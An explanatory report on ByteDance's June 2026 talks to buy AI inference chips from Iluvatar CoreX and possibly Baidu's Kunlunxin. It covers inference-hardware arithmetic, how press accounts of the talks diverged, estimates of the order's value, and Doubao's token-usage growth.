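# ByteDance's June 2026 talks to buy AI inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX and Baidu

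## What inference chips do, and who the companies are

In mid-June 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in talks to buy AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a chip designer in Shanghai, and was also considering chips from Kunlunxin, a subsidiary of the internet company Baidu. Its sources expected Iluvatar CoreX to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, most of them for inference, according to the Reuters text in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

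Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training is the earlier computation that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what output the model gives for a particular input. Both run on the same broad class of hardware but place different demands on it, so a chip that would be a poor choice for training a large model may still be a sensible one for inference.

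### Tokens and AI chips

A token is the unit of text, image or video data that a model reads or produces, and token counts are the usual measure of how much people use an AI service. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, a guide from a storage software company, equates a prompt of 64,000 tokens with a 200-page book. Video uses tokens much faster. DoNews' *火山引擎*, a Chinese news page on ByteDance's cloud business, gives the March 2026 price of the company's Seedance 2.0 video model as 46 yuan per million tokens, or about 1 yuan per second of video. At that price, each second of video uses roughly 22,000 tokens, equivalent to about 16,000 English words.

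An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for AI computation, which consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the GPU, which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that GPUs account for roughly 80% of accelerator revenue; most of the rest comes from chips designed for AI from the start, such as Google's TPUs.

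"Inference chip" is a loose term. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Google engineers Ma and Patterson point out that inference versions of GPUs and TPUs have historically been cut-down training products, with fewer chips in the system or a smaller chip with less memory or performance. They knew of no GPU or TPU designed solely for running language models.

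An accelerator needs memory to hold the model, as well as arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read data from that memory. The most powerful chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. HBM is expensive and in short supply. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, reads about 2 terabytes (TB) a second.

### One request, step by step

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. The chip can apply each parameter it loads to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. The chip also stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation at every later step.

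The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This phase is called decode. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory, and it uses each parameter only once. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, so the arithmetic units are idle for much of each step. Reading memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation.

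A simple division therefore gives the shortest possible step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses it for short conversations, and *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) adds the cache:

time per step = (bytes of parameters + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 20 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 20 gigabytes (GB) at every step. With a bandwidth of 1 TB a second, each read takes 20 milliseconds, so the chip can generate about 50 tokens a second, one per step. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth would be no faster.

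Fifty tokens a second is faster than anyone reads, but it is too little output to justify using a whole chip for one person. Operators therefore run many conversations through the model together, which is called batching. Each step then produces one new token for every conversation in the batch, according to *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian research institute imec. The chip still reads the parameters only once per step. With 64 users, the maximum output rises to 64 × 50, or 3,200 tokens a second, and each user still gets 50.

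That figure leaves out the cache, and each of the 64 conversations needs its own. A cache's size depends on the model's design and grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 537 MB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB the model's parameters take up. The table below uses those cache sizes for the 20-billion-parameter example, though a model of that size would probably need somewhat more.

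| Conversations in the batch | Length of each | Data read per step | Steps per second | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cache not counted | 20 GB | 50 | 50 |
| 64 | cache not counted | 20 GB | 50 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 4,000 tokens | 54 GB | 18 | about 1,180 |
| 1 | 128,000 tokens | 37 GB | 27 | 27 |

Batching has another limit, reached when the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by ByteDance engineers and academic colleagues, calculates this limit for the A100 by dividing the chip's 312 trillion operations a second by its memory bandwidth of 2 TB a second, which gives a batch of 156 tokens. Beyond that, a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer and saves nothing. Erdil recommends sending the extra requests to another copy of the model.

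These figures are upper bounds. *Inference Arithmetic*, a technical guide to the same calculation, cites benchmarks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which real systems reached 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput.

ByteDance's own models are also not dense. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a ByteDance model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that much of it is divided into blocks called experts and each token goes through only a few of them. For a single user, the example above roughly holds. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads far more than 20 billion parameters per step. All 200 billion have to stay in memory.

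### Why many modest chips can do the work

In training, thousands of chips work on one model and repeatedly stop to combine their results, so one lagging GPU can hold up all the others. ByteDance has published a good deal about the difficulties this causes. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 of the company's large training jobs from the first five months of 2024 and found that lagging GPUs delayed 42.5% of them by at least 10%. The scheduler on the cluster that ran these jobs gives each job GPUs of a single type.

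Breakdowns spread in the same way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that occupied 9,600 GPUs for three months. The job spent up to 97% of that time on productive work, but only because a purpose-built system quickly found faulty machines and restarted the job without them.

Inference has no such common step, because each user's request is independent of the others. An operator can load a copy of the model onto each chip, or each small group of chips, and divide the requests among them. A slow chip delays only the users it serves. The copies can run on different makes of chip if the software supports each one. Buying tens of thousands of middling chips is therefore plausible for inference in a way it would not be for training a leading model.

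ByteDance has also used different chips to run a single copy of a model. Zhu and colleagues ran the parts that depend on memory on Nvidia's H20, which has more memory and bandwidth, and the experts on the L40S, which does arithmetic cheaply. This setup produced up to 1.86 times as much output per unit of cost as Nvidia's serving software did on H20s alone. Both are Nvidia chips that run the same software, so the experiment is weaker evidence about mixing chips from different makers.

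Inference is less demanding than training on the links between chips, memory bandwidth and software, according to Li Yuxuan, head of AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese AI company ModelBest. Lv and Chen (2026) cite this view in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The point about bandwidth seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, where bandwidth is the deciding factor.

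The two can be partly reconciled. A chip with half the bandwidth gives each user half the speed, and adding a second chip restores the total output across users. In the example, each user would get 25 tokens a second, which is still fast enough for chat. That speed is less suitable for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and buying more chips to run more copies of the model doesn't shorten each user's wait.

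According to Li, inference takes a far larger share of computing demand than training does. The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) calls inference "the lighter workload", which is fair for a single request but not for total demand.

### Where the advantage runs out

The argument depends on a copy of the model fitting on one chip or a few, and the largest models do not fit. With standard software, Zhu and colleagues needed at least eight 80 GB GPUs to serve models of 132 and 141 billion parameters, and more than one server for a model of 317 billion. On the 48 GB L40S, all three models needed several servers, and the weak connections between the chips left much of their capacity unused.

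Once a model spans many chips, inference starts to resemble training, with constant traffic between processors. But Ma and Patterson note that inference messages are small and frequent, so the delay on each one matters more than the volume the network can carry. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that Huawei spread a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek across 288 processor dies, two to a chip, and obtained 2,400 tokens a second per chip. Sending tokens out to the experts and collecting the results took about 36% of each step's time, on a network Huawei had built for the purpose.

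Splitting a model across chips speeds up an individual user's answer because each chip reads only its share of the parameters, but the gain shrinks as more chips are added. Erdil derives a formula for the number of chips that gives the fastest output. If the 20-billion-parameter example has 50 layers, Erdil's figures of four exchanges per layer and about a microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips put that number at about 22. Those chips produce a token in roughly 2.4 milliseconds instead of 20, so 22 times the hardware gives about eight times the speed. Adding more chips makes the output slower. With slower links, both the best number of chips and the gain are smaller.

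Long prompts make inference harder even for a small model. At the Llama 3 8B cache size, sixty-four conversations of 128,000 tokens each would need about 1,100 GB for the caches alone. No single chip holds that much, so the operator has to cut the batch, which reduces the saving that made the chip economical. Prefill also gets harder, because the work of relating every token in the prompt to every other grows with the square of the prompt's length. ByteDance's requests were much shorter when Zhu and colleagues sampled them for their tests, and the median request had 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens. But their paper dates from April 2025, and AI agents that work through long documents or whole code bases have become much more common since.

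Ma and Patterson list image and video generation among the trends that demand more memory than text does. But some generators use diffusion, in which the model produces the whole image at once and then refines it over repeated passes, and these need only extra arithmetic. A chip chosen because it was adequate for chat could therefore have too little memory or too little arithmetic capacity for generating images and video.

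### The companies

ByteDance, based in Beijing, owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin and is one of China's largest spenders on AI infrastructure. Its AI chatbot and the family of models behind it are both called Doubao. Volcano Engine, its cloud business, sells access to those models to other companies. In June 2026, *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) put Volcano Engine's share of the Chinese market for AI models sold through public clouds at 49.5%. *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, from ByteDance Seed, the division that develops the models, shows the February 2026 generation going to both the Doubao app and Volcano Engine's customers, so the same chips may end up serving Doubao's users or a paying business.

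Iluvatar CoreX designs GPUs in Shanghai and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Until then, it had sold mainly to government projects. Its Zhikai chips are for inference and its Tiangai chips are for training. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and competes with ByteDance in AI. Its chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, already sells to the internet company Tencent.

ByteDance's two existing major Chinese suppliers are Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group that makes the Ascend line of AI chips, and Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer. Lv and Chen write that Ascend chips mainly handle training and Cambricon's handle some of the more demanding inference, while Zhikai chips would take on high-volume online traffic.

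Nvidia, an American company, holds most of the world market for AI accelerators, and all of these suppliers hope to replace its GPUs in China. US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

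## What was reported about the talks in June 2026

Reuters published its report on the morning of 15 June, Beijing time, citing two people with knowledge of the talks who withheld their names because the talks were not public. According to The Standard's text of the report, they said a deal would make Iluvatar CoreX ByteDance's third major domestic supplier of GPUs, after Huawei and Cambricon. They connected the chips with ByteDance's efforts to win more customers for Doubao and warned that the details could still change. ByteDance, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu and Tencent did not respond to requests for comment.

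The sources were much vaguer about Baidu. They said ByteDance was "considering" Kunlunxin chips, and Reuters gave no number or date for them. Some early headlines nevertheless described talks for both companies' chips. The title of 凤凰网's *外媒：字节跳动洽谈为AI推理采购天数智芯、百度芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary from the same morning, says ByteDance is negotiating for both, but the text says it is only considering Baidu's. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, did the same a day later in *ByteDance in talks for Iluvatar, Baidu Kunlunxin AI chips*.

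The sources said the two companies had not yet agreed a deal in mid-June, but that Iluvatar CoreX was expected to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance before the end of the year. Reuters did not say whether the negotiations were nearly over or the number was more of a hope than a schedule.

### Two further reports on 18 June

Three days later Lv and Chen, citing industry sources, reported in Yicai that ByteDance was in talks to buy 50,000 chips. The quantity and the "third supplier" ranking match those in the Reuters report. Lv and Chen don't say how many people they spoke to, so it is hard to tell how far their report independently confirms the Reuters one.

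They do add the product names. Their English text says the talks centre on the Zhikai series for inference and the Tiangai series for training, but the inclusion of Tiangai is doubtful. *ByteDance ramps up procurement of domestic chips* (2026), which appeared on a metals-market news site the same day and seems to draw on the same information, matches the chips under negotiation to the Zhikai series and mentions Tiangai only as the series for training. A translator could easily misread that remark as meaning that Tiangai chips were also under negotiation. Reuters' sources had said that "most" of the chips were for inference, so the rest could include Tiangai chips, but this is not evidence that they do.

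Lv and Chen also offer a commercial reason for the talks. Li Yuxuan of ModelBest told them that large internet companies buy from several chipmakers to secure supply, strengthen their bargaining position and reduce costs. By that reasoning, ByteDance could want a third domestic supplier even if that supplier's chips were no better than those of the first two.

That afternoon, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *As ByteDance spends billions on AI, which Chinese chip start-ups stand to gain?* (Liu and Cao, 2026). The article cites two people familiar with the matter who said that ByteDance had already "quietly bought" tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX at a favourable price and was discussing possible orders with a few other Chinese chipmakers. Neither ByteDance nor Iluvatar CoreX immediately responded.

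On the same day, Yicai reported that ByteDance was still negotiating and the *South China Morning Post* reported that it had finished. Liu and Cao's sources may have been describing the same deal, by then concluded, or an earlier order, with the 50,000 chips still to come. If it was the same deal, that would explain why Reuters' sources were confident about shipments in 2026. But "tens of thousands" fits either possibility, and there is too little detail to choose between them. Neither newspaper describes a delivery.

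### How the talks became an order

Liu and Cao had sources for a completed purchase. Several Chinese articles arrived at one without any.

Accounts of the talks began to change within hours. The portal 中华网 ran the headline *字节跳动拟采购至少5万颗AI芯片，天数智芯一度拉升涨近15%* (2026), which says ByteDance "plans to buy" at least 50,000 chips. Reuters had given that number as the shipments its sources expected, and had not attributed a plan to ByteDance. The article also garbles the reason for the sources' anonymity, saying that the company declined to disclose names.

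By 25 June, at least one column was treating the plan as publicly announced. DoNews' *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (2026), which is about Iluvatar CoreX, begins by saying that ByteDance had just "released a plan" to buy the chips. The column cites no announcement, and ByteDance had not answered Reuters' questions. It calls the order a huge success in Iluvatar CoreX's history and ends by treating the cooperation as complete, though it twice says "if" the deal goes through.

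A longer article on 3 July, 钛媒体's *国产 AI 算力革命，走向「让子弹飞」时刻*, refers to "this order" of 50,000 Zhikai chips and describes Iluvatar CoreX as one of ByteDance's two suppliers for inference, alongside Cambricon. Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX would become the third domestic supplier if the companies agreed a deal, whereas the July article says this will happen if Iluvatar CoreX delivers all the chips. The article treats the agreement as settled but cites no new source for it.

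These articles add no evidence for or against a purchase. In June, the evidence for one consisted of the reports by Reuters, Yicai and the *South China Morning Post*, all based on unnamed sources.

### The Kunlunxin denial and the Alibaba rumour

Two weeks after Reuters published the story, a source denied the part about Kunlunxin. On 29 June, news that Kunlunxin planned to list its shares in Hong Kong came with a claim that ByteDance was considering its chips. At 12:03 that day, Yicai's Chinese service published a brief item by Lv Qian, one of the two reporters on the 18 June story. *字节跳动考虑合作百度昆仑芯？* (2026) quotes a person close to the matter as saying that ByteDance "currently has no intention" of working with Kunlunxin.

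The *China Securities Journal* got the same reply. Its item, *接近字节跳动人士回应市场传闻* (2026), was online by 15:24 and describes the speaker more precisely, as a person close to ByteDance. Both newspapers give the reply in identical Chinese, so they probably heard from one person or from people repeating an agreed line.

The denial was not an official statement. It came from one anonymous source, while Reuters had two, although a person close to ByteDance should be well placed to know. It also covers only ByteDance's intentions at the end of June. Reuters' 15 June report and the 29 June denial could both be right, because ByteDance may have considered Kunlunxin and then lost interest. A buyer negotiating on price may also prefer not to appear keen. If the denial is true, ByteDance was not about to add Kunlunxin as a supplier.

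Neither item contains a denial of the Iluvatar CoreX talks, but that means little because the reporters' question was about Kunlunxin.

钛媒体 compresses the timeline and gets the order of events wrong. It says that the Kunlunxin report appeared in late June, that ByteDance's side quickly denied it, and that Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, was then rumoured to have approached Iluvatar CoreX and might well become its next customer. But DoNews had already published the Alibaba rumour in almost the same words on 25 June, four days before the denial. Neither article cites even an anonymous source, and the rumour's origin remains unknown, so it deserves much less weight than the ByteDance reports.

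On an earnings call on 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said he expected most of the company's new AI chips from 2027 onwards to come from T-Head, its chip subsidiary. According to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主*, Wu added that Alibaba would also buy other Chinese chips for part of its internal inference. Iluvatar CoreX could be one of the suppliers, as could most of its competitors, but Wu did not name it in his reported remarks.

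### The size of the order

None of the June reports gives a price, but brokers' estimates allow a rough calculation. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker that Reuters cites, put the average selling price of a Zhikai chip at 12,000 yuan, or about $1,775. For 50,000 chips:

50,000 × 12,000 yuan = 600 million yuan, or about $89 million

The order would be worth 58% of Iluvatar CoreX's 2025 revenue, which was 1.034 billion yuan. It would also include more chips than the company shipped in all of 2025. DoNews, citing the market research firm IDC, reports that those shipments totaled 45,000 GPUs of all kinds.

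For ByteDance, the same sum is only 0.3% of its reported 200 billion yuan budget for AI infrastructure in 2026.

The real price could be lower or higher. Liu and Cao's sources spoke of a favourable price, and a buyer of this size would expect a discount on the average. But the average may mostly reflect older products. DoNews describes three generations of Zhikai chips: the first dates from 2022, the second appeared in late 2025 and was still shipping in small numbers, and the third was due to enter mass production in the second half of 2026. An order that Iluvatar CoreX fills late in 2026 might include newer and probably more expensive chips. The order could also be larger, since 50,000 chips was the reported minimum.

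The biggest uncertainty is whether the order includes Tiangai training chips. No price for them appears in these reports, but the 2025 figures allow a rough estimate. Guosen Securities, another broker, estimated that the company's inference chips sold for an average of 11,700 yuan that year. At that price, Zhikai revenue of 339 million yuan represents about 29,000 chips, which leaves some 16,000 of the 45,000 GPUs counted by IDC. GPU sales made up about 90% of the company's revenue, so those 16,000 chips brought in roughly 590 million yuan, or about 37,000 yuan each. This estimate is crude because it combines IDC's count with the company's accounts and a broker's estimate, but it suggests that a training chip costs around three times as much as an inference chip.

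The table shows how much the total changes under different assumptions. The 20% discount and the one-fifth share of Tiangai chips are illustrative figures that no source reports.

| Assumption for 50,000 chips | Average price per chip | Total | Share of Iluvatar CoreX's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Zhikai, Huatai's price | 12,000 yuan | 600 million yuan | 58% |
| All Zhikai, Guosen's price | 11,700 yuan | 585 million yuan | 57% |
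| All Zhikai, 20% below Huatai's price | 9,600 yuan | 480 million yuan | 46% |
| One-fifth Tiangai at 37,000 yuan, the rest Zhikai at Huatai's price | 17,000 yuan | 850 million yuan | 82% |

In every case the order is very important to the seller and well under 1% of the buyer's budget.

The broker Huatai forecast that Iluvatar CoreX would ship more than 100,000 chips in 2026, 139% more than in 2025, and bring in 3.04 billion yuan in revenue. An order for 50,000 Zhikai chips at 12,000 yuan each would account for up to half of those chips but only a fifth of the revenue, so most of the forecast revenue growth would have to come from more expensive products.

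### Investors and analysts

Investors reacted before any of these details were clear. Iluvatar CoreX's shares rose 15% in Hong Kong on the morning of 15 June, and Baidu's went from a loss to a gain, according to the financial news service Gelonghui in *天数智芯拉升* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX rose again on 18 June, opening more than 7% higher. *港股异动* (2026), a market note from Zhitong Finance, gives a price of HK$559.5 that morning and links the rise to the talks.

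钛媒体 says the shares reached a record HK$887.5 three days after the first report, which would be 18 June. The price would have had to rise another 59% from HK$559.5 in the rest of that day's trading, so the date is probably wrong, or else the price is.

The rise in the shares shows that investors found the report believable and thought a ByteDance order would be valuable. DoNews takes the rise as apparent confirmation of the news. This is circular, since investors were buying because of the news and had no obvious way of knowing whether an order existed.

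Analysts and trade journalists were more interested in the customer than in the money. A large internet company is harder to win as a customer than the government projects Iluvatar CoreX was used to, because it can compare the chips with others it already runs. In *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (DIGITIMES), Chen (2026) thought the purchase could become one of the most significant commercial wins so far for China's AI chip industry. Chen's opening sentence calls the purchase a "reported plan", but the headline goes further by describing "orders" that "mark" a breakthrough.

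The analysts in Liu and Cao's article considered Iluvatar CoreX the best placed of the smaller chipmakers that might sell to ByteDance, a group that also includes Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. Liu and Cao add that these suppliers stand to benefit only if they can deliver at scale. For Iluvatar CoreX, that would mean producing more chips for one customer in about six months than it shipped to all its customers in 2025.

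## Doubao's growth and the twelve-fold figure

Doubao's token use had grown much more than twelve-fold in eighteen months. Some later accounts of the talks add the twelve-fold figure and credit it to Reuters, but it probably didn't come from there.

### Where "twelve-fold" comes from

The Reuters text in The Standard contains no growth rate or token count. Its only reference to growth is that ByteDance "expands the customer base" for Doubao. The Next Web's retelling has no figure either, and the opening of the DIGITIMES version mentions rising inference demand without quantifying it. Newspapers often shorten agency reports, so a longer Reuters text could contain the twelve-fold figure, but these three versions do not support it.

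The twelve-fold ratio does match an older pair of figures. In December 2025 The American Bazaar, a news site summarising a *South China Morning Post* report, put Doubao's usage at more than 50 trillion tokens a day, up from 4 trillion in December 2024, a 12.5-fold rise in twelve months.

Eighteen months after December 2024 is June 2026, the month of the Reuters report. Most likely someone kept the old ratio and starting date but moved the end date to the present. The count had reached 180 trillion a day by June 2026, so it rose 45-fold over those eighteen months.

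The American Bazaar also attributes the tokens to the chatbot, but the count covers all Doubao models, including use by businesses, so even the correct ratio doesn't measure the app's growth.

### The token series

Volcano Engine releases the daily token count at irregular intervals, usually as a threshold such as "over 30 trillion". National Business Daily's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026) gives the first and latest figures in the series, 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and 180 trillion in June 2026. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives the figure for March 2025.

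The mid-2025 value in the table below is calculated from an article in the Chinese newsletter datayuan (2025), *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*. It reported that daily usage was over 30 trillion tokens at the end of September, more than 80% above the level at the end of May. That puts May at 16 or 17 trillion.

The Chinese news outlet LatePost reported the first figure above 100 trillion daily tokens. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) repeats it and adds that usage had risen by over 60% in less than two months. Eight days later, Volcano Engine announced 120 trillion, which Cheng (2026) reported for China Daily in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*.

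| Date | Tokens per day | Multiple of December 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | 0.03 | National Business Daily |
| December 2024 | 4 trillion | 1 | The American Bazaar |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | 3.2 | KrASIA |
| End of May 2025 | 16–17 trillion | about 4 | calculated from datayuan |
| September 2025 | over 30 trillion | 7.5 | KrASIA |
| December 2025 | over 50 trillion | 12.5 | The American Bazaar |
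| 25 March 2026 | over 100 trillion | 25 | CnTechPost |
| 2 April 2026 | over 120 trillion | 30 | Cheng |
| June 2026 | over 180 trillion | 45 | National Business Daily |

The jump from 100 to 120 trillion in eight days is probably due to the thresholds, or to LatePost's figure being a few weeks old. As of early December 2026, ByteDance does not appear to have released a total later than June's.

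When Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced the June figure, he said that growth showed no sign of slowing, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Daily usage grew by about 5 trillion tokens a week both from December to early April and from April to late June, but percentage growth slowed. Usage grew to 2.4 times its starting level in the first period, which lasted about fifteen weeks, and to 1.5 times in the second, which lasted twelve.

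TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China's total at more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June. If the two counts use the same definition, Doubao accounts for roughly 36% of that total.

### What the count includes

The Doubao models are used in many places besides the chatbot. Securities Times' *Token调用量突破一百八十万亿 豆包大模型跨越“质变点”*, a second report on the June event, states that more than 1.1 million businesses and individuals use Volcano Engine's model platform. ByteDance's programmers use the models to write code. According to the first Securities Times report, over 700 million phones, cars and other devices carry Doubao models. That report attributes the recent growth to coding, AI agents and video generation. An agent is a program in which the model carries out a task over many steps, calling other software as it goes.

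Customers seem to be using video generation more for work. 纪 reports Tan as saying that they used to generate most of their video at weekends, mainly for fun, but that weekday use overtook weekend use after the Seedance 2.0 video model came out.

ByteDance publishes no breakdown of the total, but ordinary chat can't account for most of it. The app had a little over 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026, so 180 trillion tokens a day would be about 900,000 per user. At 730 tokens a request, the median in ByteDance's 2025 sample, each user would have to send more than 1,200 requests a day.

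Outside customers may not account for most of it either. According to Securities Times, IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in the whole of 2025. Volcano Engine's 49.5% share works out at:

1,944 trillion × 0.495 ÷ 365 = 2.6 trillion tokens a day

The Doubao series suggests an average of around 20 trillion tokens a day for that year, so IDC's figure is only about an eighth of the total. IDC probably leaves out ByteDance's own products, though it may also define a token call more narrowly. Either way, the gap is hard to reconcile with Cheng's view that the April total reflected "explosive enterprise demand".

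### Why tokens are a poor measure of chips

A chip does much less work per token when reading a prompt (prefill) than when writing an answer (decode), and Volcano Engine's prices reflect this. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, its flagship language model from June 2026, it charges 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens.

Volcano Engine charges even less for repeated text. If the key-value cache already covers the beginning of a new prompt, the system can reuse it, and that part costs only 1.2 yuan per million tokens. This matters most for agents, which typically send the model the whole history of a task at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model receives 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000, of which only 40,000 are new.

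The advertised prices show how common such repetition is. Zhang, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, gives the combined cost of the same model in coding and agent work as 1.96 yuan per million tokens. If that is a weighted average of the three list prices, then:

1.2 × cached share + 6 × new input share + 30 × output share = 1.96

The shares of cached input, new input and output must add up to one, so the range of possible mixes is narrow. At least 84% of the tokens must be cached, even with no output, and output can't exceed 2.6%. A mix of 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output fits almost exactly. Volcano Engine presumably chose a favourable case to advertise. It is unclear from press reports whether the 180 trillion figure includes cached tokens. If it does, a large part of the total may take very little computing.

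The number of tokens can also change while the useful work stays the same. In October 2025 Volcano Engine introduced a setting for shorter reasoning in Doubao 1.6, and datayuan reports that it cut output tokens by 77.5% with no loss of quality in the company's own tests.

Video, by contrast, raises the token count. If Seedance 2.0's rate of roughly 22,000 tokens per second is for 720p video at 24 frames a second, a common format, it uses about one token for every thousand pixels. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels, so a second of 4K video would use close to 200,000 tokens at the same number of tokens per pixel. Seedance 2.5, which was due in July, makes clips of up to 30 seconds. A 30-second clip at 22,000 tokens per second would add 660,000 tokens, the same as 900 median chat requests.

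Model size matters too. Volcano Engine sells a smaller Turbo version alongside Doubao 2.1 Pro, and a token from either counts as one.

### How much of the load 50,000 chips could carry

With those reservations, the token count still gives a rough idea of how large the reported order is. There are 86,400 seconds in a day:

180 trillion ÷ 86,400 = about 2.1 billion tokens a second

If each of 50,000 chips handled 1,000 tokens a second, together they would handle 50 million a second, or 2.4% of the average load. The 1,000 figure is an assumption, and doubling it would double the share.

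| Assumed tokens per second per chip | Share of the June 2026 load on 50,000 chips | Chips needed for the whole load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24% | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 2.1 million |
| 2,400 | 5.8% | 870,000 |
| 10,000 | 24% | 210,000 |

The 2,400 figure is Huawei's result with the DeepSeek model, on more powerful hardware and a purpose-built network. The first row is clearly too pessimistic as an average for ByteDance, which can't have anywhere near 21 million chips.

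A single speed for all tokens is unrealistic, so the next table assumes that a chip can read 5,000 new tokens a second or write 500, and that cached tokens take no time. These speeds are also illustrative, and assuming no time for cached tokens understates the chip's work, because it still has to hold and read the cache.

| Mix of tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | Chips needed for the whole load | Share on 50,000 chips |
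|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat requests | 0% | 78% | 22% | 1.24 million | 4% |
| Mixed use | 50% | 40% | 10% | 580,000 | 9% |
| Coding and agents | 89% | 10% | 1% | 83,000 | 60% |

The first row uses the proportions of the median chat request, the last uses the mix derived from Volcano Engine's advertised price, and the middle one is a guess. The chips' share of the load varies by a factor of fifteen across the rows, even though their speed is the same in each. The 60% is surely too high, since it treats all of Doubao's traffic as heavily cached text and ignores video, but it shows that the headline count is a poor guide to hardware needs.

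These figures are daily averages, but ByteDance needs enough chips for the busiest hours. If the peak is twice the average, each share is halved. The load was also growing during the talks. At 1,000 tokens a second each, 50,000 chips would process 4.3 trillion tokens a day, about as much as the daily load grew every six days in spring 2026.

Doubao's growth is therefore a good reason for ByteDance to want more inference chips, but it doesn't explain why ByteDance would want 50,000 of them or why it would buy them from Iluvatar CoreX.

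### Users, prices and revenue

The number of people using the app has risen quickly, though more slowly than the number of tokens. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to people familiar with ByteDance's internal data whom TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) cites. By mid-2026 it had more than 200 million, LatePost reported. Daily users roughly doubled in that half-year while tokens rose 3.6 times, so most of the token growth came either from heavier use per person or from outside the app. In September 2026 the research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users, the most of any Chinese AI app, according to TMTPost's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. (TMTPost is the English name of 钛媒体.)

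The Doubao app earns almost nothing. iFeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites LatePost's finding that the app took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from commissions on online shopping. That is under 0.005 yuan per daily user.

LatePost also estimated that Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May 2026, based on public prices for model access, profit margins and users' habits. The actual cost could be quite different, but the estimate would have to be at least ten times too high for the app to break even.

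Businesses bring in far more. TMTPost reports that ByteDance put the annualised revenue of its whole model business at $4 billion at the end of July. In November EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gave the same amount, set against an estimated $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. At the exchange rate in the Reuters report, $4 billion a year is about 74 million yuan a day. Divided by the June token count:

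74 million yuan ÷ 180 trillion tokens = 0.41 yuan per million tokens

This is only a third of what Volcano Engine charges for cached input, the lowest of the three rates for its flagship model. Some customers use cheaper models or get discounts, but the figure is probably low mainly because ByteDance's own products generate most of the tokens, and nobody pays for those directly. If every paying customer paid 1.96 yuan per million tokens, $4 billion a year would buy about 38 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the total. That is not far from the eighth that IDC's figures suggest for 2025.

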